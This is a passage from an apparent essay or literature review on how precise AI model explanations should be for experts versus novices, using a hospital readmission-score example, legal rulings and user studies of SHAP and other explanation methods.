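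Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in decisions made by a language model standing in for a human auditor. It had to judge whether another model's training data had included toxic comments, after seeing between one and five of the most important internal features. An ideal reader would have gained almost nothing from features beyond the third, but the language model's improvement in accuracy rose from 2 percentage points with three features to 4 with five. A less able reader therefore sometimes needs a more complete explanation, including detail that would be redundant for an ideal reader.

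### Experts who decide by the gist

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, another NIST report, gives a more direct reason to doubt that experts need finer numbers. It draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the same information in several forms at once. The verbatim form keeps the exact detail, such as "34%", while coarser forms, called gists, keep the meaning. One gist of the man's score is that his risk is higher than most patients', and a simpler one is that he has some real risk rather than essentially none. According to the theory, people making decisions prefer the least precise form that still captures a distinction they care about.

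Within their own field, experts rely on gists more than novices do. Broniatowski cites NASA engineers who sort the options for cargo launches into "costly" and "costless". He also describes a model that estimates a 5–10% chance of bacterial infection and recommends against antibiotics. An experienced physician may prescribe them anyway to an especially vulnerable patient, on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry. The physician can make the right choice even if her probability estimates are wrong. Consistent with this, *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) mentions a finding that less experienced medical students can sometimes recall specific cases better than seasoned practitioners. The practitioners may have remembered the gist of each case and forgotten the details.

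Novices are more likely to take a figure literally. Broniatowski imagines several models that detect malicious online accounts. One has a perfect score on one measure because every account it flagged was malicious. An inexperienced student would choose it, but an experienced modeller would think the score too good to be true and suspect, for example, that the model catches only a handful of cases. Another model looks terrible because it is right only 26.7% of the time, but an expert sees that reversing its answers would make them right 73.3% of the time, since there are only two possible answers.

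If this is how experts and novices read numbers, the usual advice looks backwards. The hospital would give the clinician an exact figure, which the clinician will reduce to "high enough to ring". It might also leave a novice to treat 25.1% and 24.9% as quite different risks.

However, the expert modeller became suspicious only because she saw the perfect score, and a label of "very good" would not have alerted her. The information people rely on when they decide can differ from the information they need on the screen. Fuzzy-trace theorists would add that people form gist memories alongside verbatim ones and don't derive them from the verbatim ones, but both kinds of memory still begin with what the person was shown. Broniatowski recommends that interpretable systems convey the gist and give no more detail than the decision requires. He cites research in which displays that emphasised the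 gist led to more trust, confidence and understanding, but people can have all of these without making better decisions.

The theory can even support the usual advice for a different reason. Whether 34% counts as high depends on the decision. It is high enough for a phone call but probably too low to keep the man in hospital. The clinician can work out the gist she needs from the figure, but a novice often can't, so the system has to supply it: "Patients with a score like yours usually get a call."

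### Less about medicine, more about the method

One reply to the challenge from fuzzy-trace theory is that experts want less detail about their own domain and more about the explanation method. A clinician doesn't need to be told why kidney disease is serious, but she might want to know how SHAP calculated each feature's contribution to the prediction.

The first half of the reply fits the research on redundancy, but the second half treats different kinds of experts as if they were the same. Broniatowski expects developers without domain knowledge to make good use of a detailed account of the mechanism. He expects people with domain knowledge but no machine learning expertise to find the same account confusing and to prefer a simple description in familiar terms. He also thinks that people with a relevant skill, such as being good with numbers, may prefer more precise information because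 they can process it. On this view, people want detail about the method when they have expertise in AI or analysis, and a clinician may have neither.

She may still need some explanation she doesn't want. One sentence could stop her from reading +0.60 as a finding about what harms patients, and a full account of the averaging over orders probably wouldn't work any better.

*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) tested some of these ideas with people who tried out systems for building machine learning models. Their ratings of whether the results made sense grouped separately from their ratings of whether they could tell how the system had produced them. So a person can do well on one and badly on the other, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. People who did better on tests of numeracy and of resisting a tempting wrong answer found it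 easier to make sense of the results. Neither expertise in the subject matter nor a measure based mainly on self-rated data science skills predicted any of the ratings. The analysis included only 38 people, so it could easily have missed real effects, and the ratings were people's own impressions. But the study doesn't support the idea that designers can use a person's field to decide how much detail to show.

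### What each user can do with the number

Fortunately, the case for different precision doesn't rest only on how people read. Suppose the clinician discovers that all of the 81-year-old's earlier admissions belong to another man with the same name. The 34% is too high, but without an explanation she can't tell by how much. The signed numbers tell her that the admissions added 0.60 in log-odds to reach a total of −0.666. She sets that factor to average by taking the 0.60 away:

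$$-0.666-0.60=-1.266,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.266}}\approx 0.22$$

At a 22% risk, a call is worth 4 × 0.22 − 1 = −0.12 units, so she doesn't make it. If he has really had no earlier admissions and the average patient has had some, his corrected risk may be even lower, and her decision would be the same.

An agency worker who is given the same number, but rings patients from a list and can't see their notes, has no way of finding the mistake. He rings at 34% whether or not he knows that the admissions added 0.60, so knowing this doesn't help him.

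Guo and colleagues allow for this kind of difference by separating a person's information from the model's. A clinician can observe things about a patient that aren't in any database. Because researchers can't always list what people know, Guo and colleagues suggest using people's unaided decisions as a stand-in. If an ideal decision-maker that already had all the model's inputs would choose better by also knowing those decisions, the people must have information that the model lacks. The hospital could run this check on its clinicians and on its agency callers.

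If the clinician can correct the record and run the model again, she should. The explanation is still useful then, because it shows her which entries are worth checking. Some facts have no place in the record. If the man's creatinine was raised only because he was dehydrated on the day of the test, the record may have no field for that, and she would have to adjust the score herself.

A more serious objection is that the clinician benefits from knowing about the mix-up, which isn't expertise. The patient could have spotted it with no medical training, and a visiting professor of cardiology could have missed it. Expertise and knowledge of the case do often go together, because a clinician reads the notes and talks to the patient, and her training helps her see that a supposed admission for heart failure doesn't fit a man with a healthy heart. But when someone has only one of them, knowledge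 of the case determines whether the number is useful. The premise that experts and novices have different things to do with an explanation is therefore true of many of them, but not because of their expertise.

### How much precision the decision requires

The example might seem to show that the clinician needs all the signed numbers. For each factor, the table gives the man's risk if that factor alone turned out to be wrong and she set it to average.

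| Factor in error | Corrected risk | Ring him above 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions | 22% | No |
| Creatinine | 29% | Yes |
| Age | 32% | Yes |
| GP visits | 39% | Yes |

The ranked list wouldn't have been enough for her. If the admissions had added only 0.40, they would still have topped the list, but removing them would have left him at 26%, and she should have rung. She needs to know that they added more than about 0.43, but the second decimal place in 0.60 makes no difference to what she does.

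A single sentence would be enough: "Ring him, unless the earlier admissions are wrong." The removal test showed that he stays above 25% even if she sets any or all of the other three factors to average. The sentence is as coarse as any gist, but for this decision it is almost as useful to her as the whole table.

The sentence works only because its writer knew the decision. If the hospital became short of staff and rang only patients above 30%, a wrong creatinine result would matter too, and the sentence would be false. The clinician may also use the score to decide on a home visit or a later discharge, each with its own threshold. Someone with several decisions to make needs the numbers to work out each answer, while a sentence is often enough for someone with only one. Clinicians probably have more decisions to make than agency callers do, which seems a better reason to give them numbers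 than their skill at reading numbers.

The conclusion needs more than the three premises. People could take in different things and have different tasks, yet the same explanation could still be best for all of them. The sentence about the admissions, for example, might serve the clinician, the caller and the patient well. The right precision differs only if the differences between users are large enough to change which version helps most, and that depends on the particular users and decisions.

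### Simplifications that mislead the people who rely on them

Some people would resist giving novices a simpler explanation even where it helps on average, because novices are the least able to notice what it leaves out. Phillips and colleagues want explanations to reflect the system's process correctly, but they accept that a brief explanation can be easy to understand without fully describing the system, and they allow for different levels of detail.

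Suppose the patient reads that his score is high because of his earlier admissions. He proves that the admissions aren't his and concludes that he has nothing to worry about, but his corrected risk is 22%, slightly above the average of 20%. The explanation was true, yet it led him to a false conclusion, which the full numbers would have ruled out for someone able to read them.

The best reply to the objection is to choose what to leave out based on what the reader will do next. The explanation "Without the earlier admissions, your risk would be about average" is hardly longer, and it prevents the mistake. It is sound despite its low completeness and resolution. The objection still holds against simplifying without checking which conclusions people draw.

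It also suggests that a novice sometimes needs information that an expert doesn't. Phillips and colleagues hold that a system should identify cases that it wasn't designed for or can't answer reliably. If the hospital built its model from the records of people over 65 and then used it for a 30-year-old woman, the data scientist would probably notice. The patient wouldn't, so her explanation should include a warning even if the rest is brief.

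### Users who need no explanation

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, doubt that every user wants an explanation or can read one. They note that even SHAP and LIME can be very difficult to understand without technical knowledge. They divide the field into two cultures. "RED" explanations help developers explore and debug models, and should be faithful to the model and the data. "BLUE" explanations are for lay users such as patients and bank customers, and should be simple. Biecek and Samek think the field pays too much attention to BLUE explanations and that it would be wiser to design explanations for developers. They argue that the emphasis on simplicity does harm because reviewers ask for studies with a wide range of users, which makes it hard to publish advanced techniques that only developers would use.

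The agency caller is a good example for them, because he gains nothing from the number and reading it takes time he could spend on the next call. Phillips and colleagues also accept that some AI systems may not require explanations. The point that some users need no explanation is an objection to a common inference from the conclusion, that every novice should get a simple explanation. It isn't an objection to the conclusion itself, since a user who needs none is an extreme case of a user who needs less.

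But the hospital can't tell in advance which novices need an explanation. The system can't distinguish a man whose record wrongly includes someone else's admissions from a man who really had them. If patients get no explanation, the mistake may go unnoticed. Letting patients ask for an explanation would put very little burden on those who don't need one.

Biecek and Samek come close to the argument in another way, by nearly combining the decision-based standard with the claim that users have different tasks. They propose that an explanation method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, and add that the benefit may be completely different for a lay user, an expert radiologist and an AI developer. They also warn that researchers who test a tool for expert radiologists on inexperienced medical students may get a false picture of it. Their scheme seems too neat in linking faithfulness with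 developers and simplicity with lay users, because a lay user may need both.

### Novices who contest a decision

Someone who wants to overturn a decision may need an exact explanation even if they are a novice in every respect. For example, a patient who didn't get a call because her score was 24% can't judge from "Your risk was not high enough" whether a complaint is worth the trouble. She missed the 25% threshold by only 0.05 in log-odds, so even a small error in her record could have kept her from getting a call. The same explanation would be true for a patient at 12%, who missed the threshold by 0.89, more than the 81-year-old's admissions added to his score.

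The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with a similar problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it provided, including a score, suggested her credit was very good.

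A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information she should have received. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data would have got the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

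The Court of Justice held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

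For the patient at 24%, that might read, "One more admission in the past year would have put you above the 25% at which we ring." This explanation leaves out most of the model, so its completeness is low. But it must be sound, or she will base her complaint on something false, and it must be exact about the one change that matters. The ruling doesn't always require giving people the exact threshold, but whoever writes the letter needs it to work out how far the data would have had to change.

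Cases like hers are evidence against the idea that novices need less precision in general. They are still consistent with the conclusion that the right precision differs, because she needs fewer factors than the data scientist does and an exact answer about one of them. The ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would probably apply to the hospital only if the score in effect determined who got a call and this significantly affected patients.

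The Austrian customer also couldn't check whether a short explanation was true. The Vienna expert's solution was to give her enough material to check it herself, though she might have needed her own expert to use it. The Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem differently. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In these cases, the most precise version goes first to a body that can check it, regardless of how much the complainant can understand.

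## What studies of experts and novices found

People disagree about whether experts or novices need more precise explanations. Teaching research suggests that extra explanation can get in an expert's way, while most people's instinct is to give experts everything. Several groups of researchers have now shown explanations of AI models to both experts and novices. Some studies measured which explanation people liked, some how far they trusted the model, and some whether they answered questions or made decisions correctly. A person can like a chart and still misread it, so a finding about one of these outcomes may not hold for the others.

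### Data scientists reading SHAP charts

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) individually observed 23 data scientists using SHAP. They classed 12 as experts and 11 as novices in machine learning, so the study concerns expertise in AI and analysis. The model predicted which Titanic passengers survived, a subject that requires no special knowledge. Participants read a SHAP tutorial, then explored the data and the model in a prepared notebook while thinking aloud, and could write their own code. Afterwards they answered ten multiple-choice questions and gave an interview. Sessions took a little over an hour.

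Some charts were simple and others were dense. Bar charts showed how much each input mattered, either overall or for one passenger. Dependence plots showed how two inputs together affected the prediction. Decision plots traced how one passenger's inputs added up to the prediction. A table of counterfactuals compared a passenger with similar ones for whom the model predicted the opposite outcome.

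The experts preferred the dense plots and the table, and one called the bar charts "too simplistic". The novices preferred the bar charts and described the rest as cluttered or confusing. Experts also kept asking how SHAP calculated its values. One couldn't tell whether a score of −0.86 was a slope, and said he would make better decisions if he could see the calculation. He wanted roughly the unit and assumptions that the fourth version of the 34% explanation adds to the third. Experts who remained unsure often ignored SHAP and wrote their own code.

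Novices trusted the SHAP charts far more than experts did. They treated the charts as ground truth, and one described them as more accurate than his own intuition. Another remembered a dependence plot as showing that men on the Titanic were more likely to survive than women, and thought that a single prediction agreed with it. Women actually survived far more often. The experts did not always have good reasons for their scepticism. When a few odd data points distorted the results, several experts blamed SHAP, and only two correctly traced the problem to the data and the model. The hospital's data scientist could make the same mistake with the high scores from one ward, and discard the chart that revealed the fault.

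Yet the novices scored higher on the questions, averaging 80.9% against the experts' 74.2%. Confidence was roughly 6 out of 7 in both groups. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap in scores more to working style than to ability. Novices read every plot closely, spent more of the session on the tutorial (12% against 9%) and returned to the plots before answering. Experts tended to study one plot of each type, skim the similar ones and rely on their first impressions. Their intuitions about the data sometimes kept them from noticing what the plots showed.

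### What 23 people can show

The gap between the groups amounts to two-thirds of one question. Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 16.4 points for novices and 17.3 for experts, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16.4^2}{11}+\frac{17.3^2}{12}}\approx 7.0\ \text{points}$$

With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to about 21 in the novices' favour. The study therefore doesn't show that novices read SHAP charts better than experts, but it makes a large advantage for experts unlikely, at least on questions like these.

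The questions probably suited the novices. Many asked people to recognise a type of plot, interpret its colours and ranges, or pick out the most important input, and close reading helps with all of these. Others asked why the model had made a wrong prediction about a passenger or whether it was overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere), where an expert's caution should help. Both kinds of question were combined in a single score out of ten.

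A bigger limitation of the claim about precision is that every participant saw all the charts. Nobody tested whether experts would have scored higher with only the dense plots, or novices with only the bar charts. The novices also got better at reading the dense plots over the hour, so hiding those plots might have put them at a disadvantage.

Long sessions with a few people are better for showing how they work. Experts started by considering the purpose of the data and formed hypotheses early. One used charts to check whether a passenger's cabin was related to their ticket class. Novices went quickly to the model's outputs and used SHAP results to choose what to look at next.

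Naqvi and colleagues had asked everyone to explore, but the experts turned part of the task into something closer to confirmation, even though most of them hadn't fixed a hypothesis before seeing any data. This makes the preferences harder to interpret, because the experts' questions about how SHAP works may come from their expertise or from their purpose. Anyone checking a hypothesis has reason to ask whether the measurements are sound. Preferences didn't always match purpose, though. One expert liked the counterfactual table because it helped with "rough hypothesis building", which is exploratory work.

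### Deciding who counts as an expert

Naqvi and colleagues failed in their first attempt to recruit experts for the comparison. They advertised on LinkedIn and machine learning forums, used a 31-question test of AI literacy with right and wrong answers, and received 400 high-scoring responses. In interviews, however, most of these people lacked the knowledge their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded the whole round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts.

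They had also tried a questionnaire on which people rated their own AI literacy. Almost everyone rated themselves highly, so it couldn't distinguish experts from novices. A study that relies only on self-ratings may therefore have many novices in its expert group.

In the second round, participants who scored 67% or more on the test counted as experts, but the researchers could overrule the score after asking about a person's experience and usual way of working. Their list of participants suggests they did this for 8 of the 23, although they say it happened rarely. Seven of the 11 novices scored above the cutoff, and one of the 12 experts scored below it. One novice scored 93.55%, the same as the highest-scoring expert. The test alone would have produced 18 experts and 5 novices. Two participants are labelled experts in one part of the paper and novices in another, which may just be an error.

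The interviewers' judgments may well have been more accurate than the test results. But if they identified experts partly by how people described their work, it is less surprising that the experts worked more purposefully and talked about it in more practised language. The experts were also fairly junior. All were 30 or younger, and half had less than 18 months of job experience. People with 20 years in the field might behave differently.

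Medical researchers usually judge expertise by years of experience or level of training rather than by tests, according to *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of studies of clinicians. The cut-offs vary. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a clinician with four years of experience counts as senior. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares radiographers with students and reports no significant difference in accuracy. It suggests that newly qualified radiographers may perform much like final-year students, so grouping them with more experienced radiographers could hide the effect of experience.

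Such misclassification makes real differences look smaller. Suppose experts would score 20 points higher than novices on some task, but a quarter of the people in each group belong in the other. The expert group's average falls by 5 points and the novice group's rises by 5, leaving a gap of only 10, which a small study could easily miss. Years of experience also indicate only one kind of expertise, and Ziadeh and Knoche found that most studies don't report all three kinds.

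### What experts and novices say they want

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added explanations to DashAI, a program for building models without writing code, and tested them on ten novices and ten experts in machine learning. Participants used SHAP, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when one input's values are shuffled between cases. Novices rated the explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy. Experts were more critical, especially of whether the explanations were complete and detailed enough.

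This is what we would expect if experts need more precision, but the evidence is weak. The difference in overall satisfaction wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.082). Novices also reported more trust, but the items on the trust questionnaire agreed poorly with one another (their reliability was 0.60, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). At least 80% of participants completed each task, but Abarca and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two groups, so the experts' complaints may be unrelated to how well they did.

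Ratings of completeness also depend on what the rater already knows. An expert can mark a SHAP explanation down because she knows that its scores for single inputs don't show how the inputs interact, while a novice who doesn't know about this limitation won't notice it. The experts' lower ratings could therefore show that they are better at spotting gaps, whether or not filling those gaps would help them.

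*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) found that experts valued some numbers more than they should have. People with and without a background in AI watched three robots cross rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three robots made the same moves but explained them differently. One gave its reasons in plain language, one described its moves in plain language without reasons, and one displayed the numbers that determined its choices. Each number was the robot's learned estimate of how good an action was in its current situation.

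Participants rated the robots on qualities such as intelligence and how easy they were to understand. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, the people with an AI background more so. The numbers showed which action the robot ranked highest but not why. Based on fuzzy-trace theory, we would expect novices to be more impressed by exact figures than experts, at least in a field the experts know well. The study measured perceptions, not performance, but it is a reason to be careful when experts say they want numbers. The hospital's data scientist, for example, may feel reassured by "+0.60" before she knows whether it is right.

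*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) measured the performance of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person decided whether each of 16 security alerts was a real threat, with an AI's recommendation shown beside it. Four of the alerts came with each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Mental workload (0–100) |
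|---|---|---|
| Display of the AI's confidence | 65% | 37.5 |
| Reasons in two or three sentences | 71% | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual, with sliders to change the inputs | 78% | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with written reasons on request | 82% | 49.6 |

The gap between the best and worst explanation types works out to less than one alert per person. Rajhans reports that novices over-trusted the written reasons, while professionals preferred explanations that they could edit or that had a clear structure. But all the figures combine the analysts with the students, so readers can't check this or see whether the two groups did best with different explanations. The study's "trust calibration" score can't settle this either, because it comes from a trust questionnaire scaled from 0 to 100 and doesn't measure whether people trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong.

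Rajhans nevertheless recommends different explanations for different jobs, and would start trainees on written reasons. That is strange advice if novices over-trust this format, especially since two of the other types of explanation led to more correct decisions overall. Rajhans works for the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and describes the guidelines as preliminary.

### The same people as experts and novices

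Experts usually differ from novices in more than expertise. They may be older, better with numbers or more used to being tested. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided this problem by using the same people as both experts and novices. They recruited 96 native English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland, who had been reading Arabic numerals since childhood but were very unlikely to know the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India.

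Participants saw handwritten digits of both kinds, each with a neural network's guess at what the digit was. Three similar digits from the training data served as the explanation. Participants could also see a standard version of every numeral. They said how much they agreed with each guess. The network was wrong about 9 of the 21 digits in each set.

People recognised the network's correct answers as correct almost every time for the familiar digits and 90% of the time for the Kannada ones. They spotted 77% of its mistakes with the familiar digits but only 43% with the Kannada ones. They didn't take longer over the Kannada mistakes, which suggests that they didn't realise how much they were missing. Their trust in the system was about the same for both sets. A novice shown three examples of "similar patients" might miss a system's mistakes in the same way, because she doesn't know how much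 patients with the same condition can vary.

The experiment shows that people without domain expertise find it harder to catch a model's mistakes, even with an explanation. It can't show what the explanation contributed, because every condition included one. In earlier work with familiar digits, Ford, Keane and their colleagues found that similar examples made people judge the network's mistakes less harshly.

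In a later experiment, reported in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) did compare two explanations. They showed 98 new participants only Kannada digits. Half saw the three training examples most similar to the digit in question, as before. The other half saw examples that were more typical of the numeral the network had guessed. If the network mistook a 7 for a 6, for instance, they would see three typical 6s, which makes it easier to notice that the digit isn't a 6.

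People who saw the typical examples judged the network correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, and took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. But they didn't rate the examples as more helpful, and they were no more trusting or satisfied. If Ford and Keane had only asked which explanation people found helpful, they would have concluded that the new method made no difference.

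The most similar examples are closer to what the network detected in that particular digit, while the typical ones show more about the numeral in general. In one sense, then, the novices did better with a less precise explanation, though it isn't obvious which kind is more precise. Ford and Keane didn't repeat the comparison with familiar digits, so the typical examples might have helped experts just as much.

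### Clinicians

Studies of clinicians come closest to the hospital's situation, but most of them test AI advice as a whole rather than the explanations that come with it. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 34 studies that looked at expertise in the clinician's own field. In nine of them, AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally. Non-experts gained more in six, and experts in two. Four of the five studies that measured attitudes found that experts considered the AI less helpful or trusted it less. But only four of the 11 studies that measured behavior found that experts followed the AI's advice less often, and the other seven found no clear relationship.

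A few studies measure the effect of the explanation separately from that of the AI's advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% accurate when it came with an explanation. The gain was small and uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The insulin study also compared plain AI advice with explained advice, but it had only four junior and four senior clinicians, and any improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

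Some of the best evidence of a difference between experts and novices comes from two studies that other papers describe. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, while experienced ones had no significant benefit. This fits the expertise reversal effect, but one group's gain can be significant and another's non-significant even when the two gains are nearly the same size.

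The other study concerns over-reliance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments in which Xu and colleagues gave lay people and primary care doctors several kinds of explanation for skin diagnoses, some written by a language model. Lay people were more likely to follow the AI when they saw the language model's explanations, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. A fluent explanation can therefore do more harm to people who know less. Simplifying it might not help, because a simple explanation of a wrong answer can be just as convincing.

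### When people like explanations that don't help

Clinicians can also be poor judges of which explanations help them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes work by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the image than when they compared the image to typical cases. The type of explanation also changed how much the radiologists relied on the AI, largely without their noticing. If the hospital's clinicians are similarly unaware, surveying them wouldn't reveal which chart improves their decisions.

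*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports on a tool that shows doctors a patient's risk over time and the importance of each input. Junior clinicians rated these features especially highly, but the three juniors in the accuracy test were right 60% of the time with the tool and 73% without it. Three people are far too few to show that the tool did any harm, but their results show why high ratings can't replace a test of accuracy.

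Evidence from other kinds of work is similar. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people who used an AI to plan nurses' shifts valued its explanations and, as eye-tracking confirmed, spent more time looking at them. Yet they accepted about as many of its suggestions as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The extra time came largely from time spent on the shift plan itself, so reading the explanations may have replaced some of their own checking. A clinician might likewise study the SHAP scores when she should be reading the patient's notes.

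In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by copying its answers.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding by Paleja and colleagues that explanations can make experts perform worse when they work alongside an AI. In the paper's own experiment with 38 people, those without explanations did somewhat better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136).

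### How much of the claim about precision has support

If experts and novices need explanations of different precision, the version that works best for experts isn't the one that works best for novices. This is a more specific claim than that the two groups react differently to explanations. To test it, researchers have to give both groups at least two versions and report how well each group does with each one. The studies with the most detail on expertise all lack some part of this design.

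| Study | Experts and novices? | Different explanations compared? | Performance for each group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naqvi and colleagues | Yes | No, everyone saw all the charts | Yes |
| Abarca and colleagues | Yes | No, only whether people saw them in turn or together | No |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, perceptions only |
| Rajhans | Yes | Yes | No, only for both groups together |
| Ford and Keane, 2022 | Yes, the same people | No | Yes |
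| Ford and Keane, 2025 | Novices only | Yes | Yes, for novices |

Xu and colleagues probably came closest to testing how to match explanations to users' expertise, because they compared several explanations and included both lay people and doctors. But those explanations may have differed in format without differing in soundness, completeness or resolution. The 2013 music study deliberately varied soundness and completeness, but none of its participants had a background in computer science.

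A proper test would also have to be much larger than most of these studies. Suppose each person saw one version, and the numbers raised experts' scores by 10 percentage points more than novices' scores. If scores varied as much as they did among the 23 data scientists, researchers would need about 90 people in each of the four combinations of group and version, or about 360 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if everyone tried both versions. The hospital could run a small trial of this kind by planting errors in made-up patient records. It would give clinicians and agency callers either the signed numbers or the sentence "Ring him, unless the earlier admissions are wrong", and count how often each group made the right decision.

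The behavioural evidence so far supports some weaker claims. People who don't know a subject miss more of a model's mistakes, and a persuasive explanation can make them more likely to follow wrong advice. Choosing different examples can help them even if they don't notice the improvement. Less experienced clinicians may also gain more from explanations than experienced ones.

The idea that experts need more detail rests almost entirely on what they say they want. Experts asked for denser charts, fuller explanations and the calculation behind the numbers, but none of these studies shows that they make better decisions with them. The robot study suggests that experts can be too easily impressed by figures. There is even less evidence that novices need less precision. Novices said they preferred simple charts, but the novice data scientists also had all the dense ones and still answered four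 out of five questions correctly.

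## What exploratory and confirmatory analyses need from an explanation

The expert data scientists in the Titanic study may have asked for more detail because they had started to confirm their own ideas. The distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis goes back to the statistician John Tukey.

In the 1950s, Tukey worked on multiple comparisons, the problem that running many tests produces some positive results by luck. Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, suspects that Tukey came to find significance tests too limited for serious applied work and learned more from his graphs. Tukey's *Exploratory Data Analysis* first appeared in print in 1970 (Hoaglin, 2003, *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis*) and in its familiar form in 1977. According to Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory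 Research (And Why it Matters)*, Tukey wanted analysts to examine data closely with numbers and graphs, without significance tests, and not to mistake the structures they found for laws of nature. He still saw a need for confirmatory testing, and wrote that "neither exploratory nor confirmatory is sufficient alone" (quoted in *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science*, 2018).

Later definitions put more weight on when the analyst formed the hypothesis. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, point out that the technique doesn't determine whether an analysis is exploratory or confirmatory, since an analyst can explore with a significance test or confirm with a graph.

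### Why a pattern needs fresh evidence

Suppose the hospital's data scientist wants to find the patients for whom the model's estimates are too high or too low. She defines 200 groups, such as people over 80 who went home on a Friday, and compares the average estimate in each group with the share who came back. The estimates are in fact too high or too low in 10 of the groups. Her test flags 80% of those groups (its power) and 5% of the others (its false-positive rate).

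On average, she flags 8 of the 10 groups with a real problem and 9.5 of the 190 harmless groups, so 54% of her 17.5 findings are false. This share is far higher than 5% because the 5% is the share of harmless groups that she flags, and harmless groups outnumber the others by 19 to 1.

She then tests only the flagged groups, using patients discharged after she made her list. About 6.4 of the real problems pass again and 0.5 of the false ones, so 7% of the surviving findings are false. Each test on fresh data multiplies the odds that a flagged pattern is real by the power divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 0.80/0.05 = 16:

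$$\frac{10}{190}\times 16=\frac{8}{9.5},\qquad \frac{8}{9.5}\times 16=\frac{6.4}{0.475}$$

If she ran the second test on the original patients, it would flag all the same groups, and the odds wouldn't change. A test is informative because its result could go against the hypothesis, but she listed these groups because their results in this data had already supported it. Feest and Devezer quote an influential 2012 paper by Wagenmakers and colleagues, who call the statistics "wonky" when someone tests a hypothesis on the data that inspired it. The original data also exaggerate the size of the problems, because luck often helps push a group's numbers high enough to make the list, and that luck usually doesn't repeat.

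Splitting the original patients into two halves, one for each test, is valid, but it lowers the power of each test to about 51%. The two tests together would leave 2.6 real findings and 0.5 false ones, so the data scientist would miss most of the problems, and 16% of her findings would still be false.

### What exploration asks for

An exploratory analysis first needs breadth from an explanation, because it can find only the patterns it covers. If the data scientist had picked 50 of the 200 groups at random, her list would have contained only two or three of the ten real problems. She can get breadth by averaging the size of the SHAP scores over all patients, drawing dependence plots, and running subgroup searches, which look for combinations of inputs that go with unusual results.

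She also needs each look to be quick, since most of them lead nowhere. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) calculate in *Divisi* that a dataset with 100 two-valued inputs has over 1.3 million possible subgroups defined by up to three conditions. If none of these subgroups were really unusual, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 65,000. Their tool, Divisi, searches only some of the subgroups. It samples some of the cases, finds the single conditions that best mark out the outcome of interest, and adds further conditions to the most promising. In one demonstration, it searched about 75,000 chatbot prompts described by 5,000 features in roughly six seconds. This approximate search can miss unusual subgroups, but it is fast enough for the user to change the question and search again.

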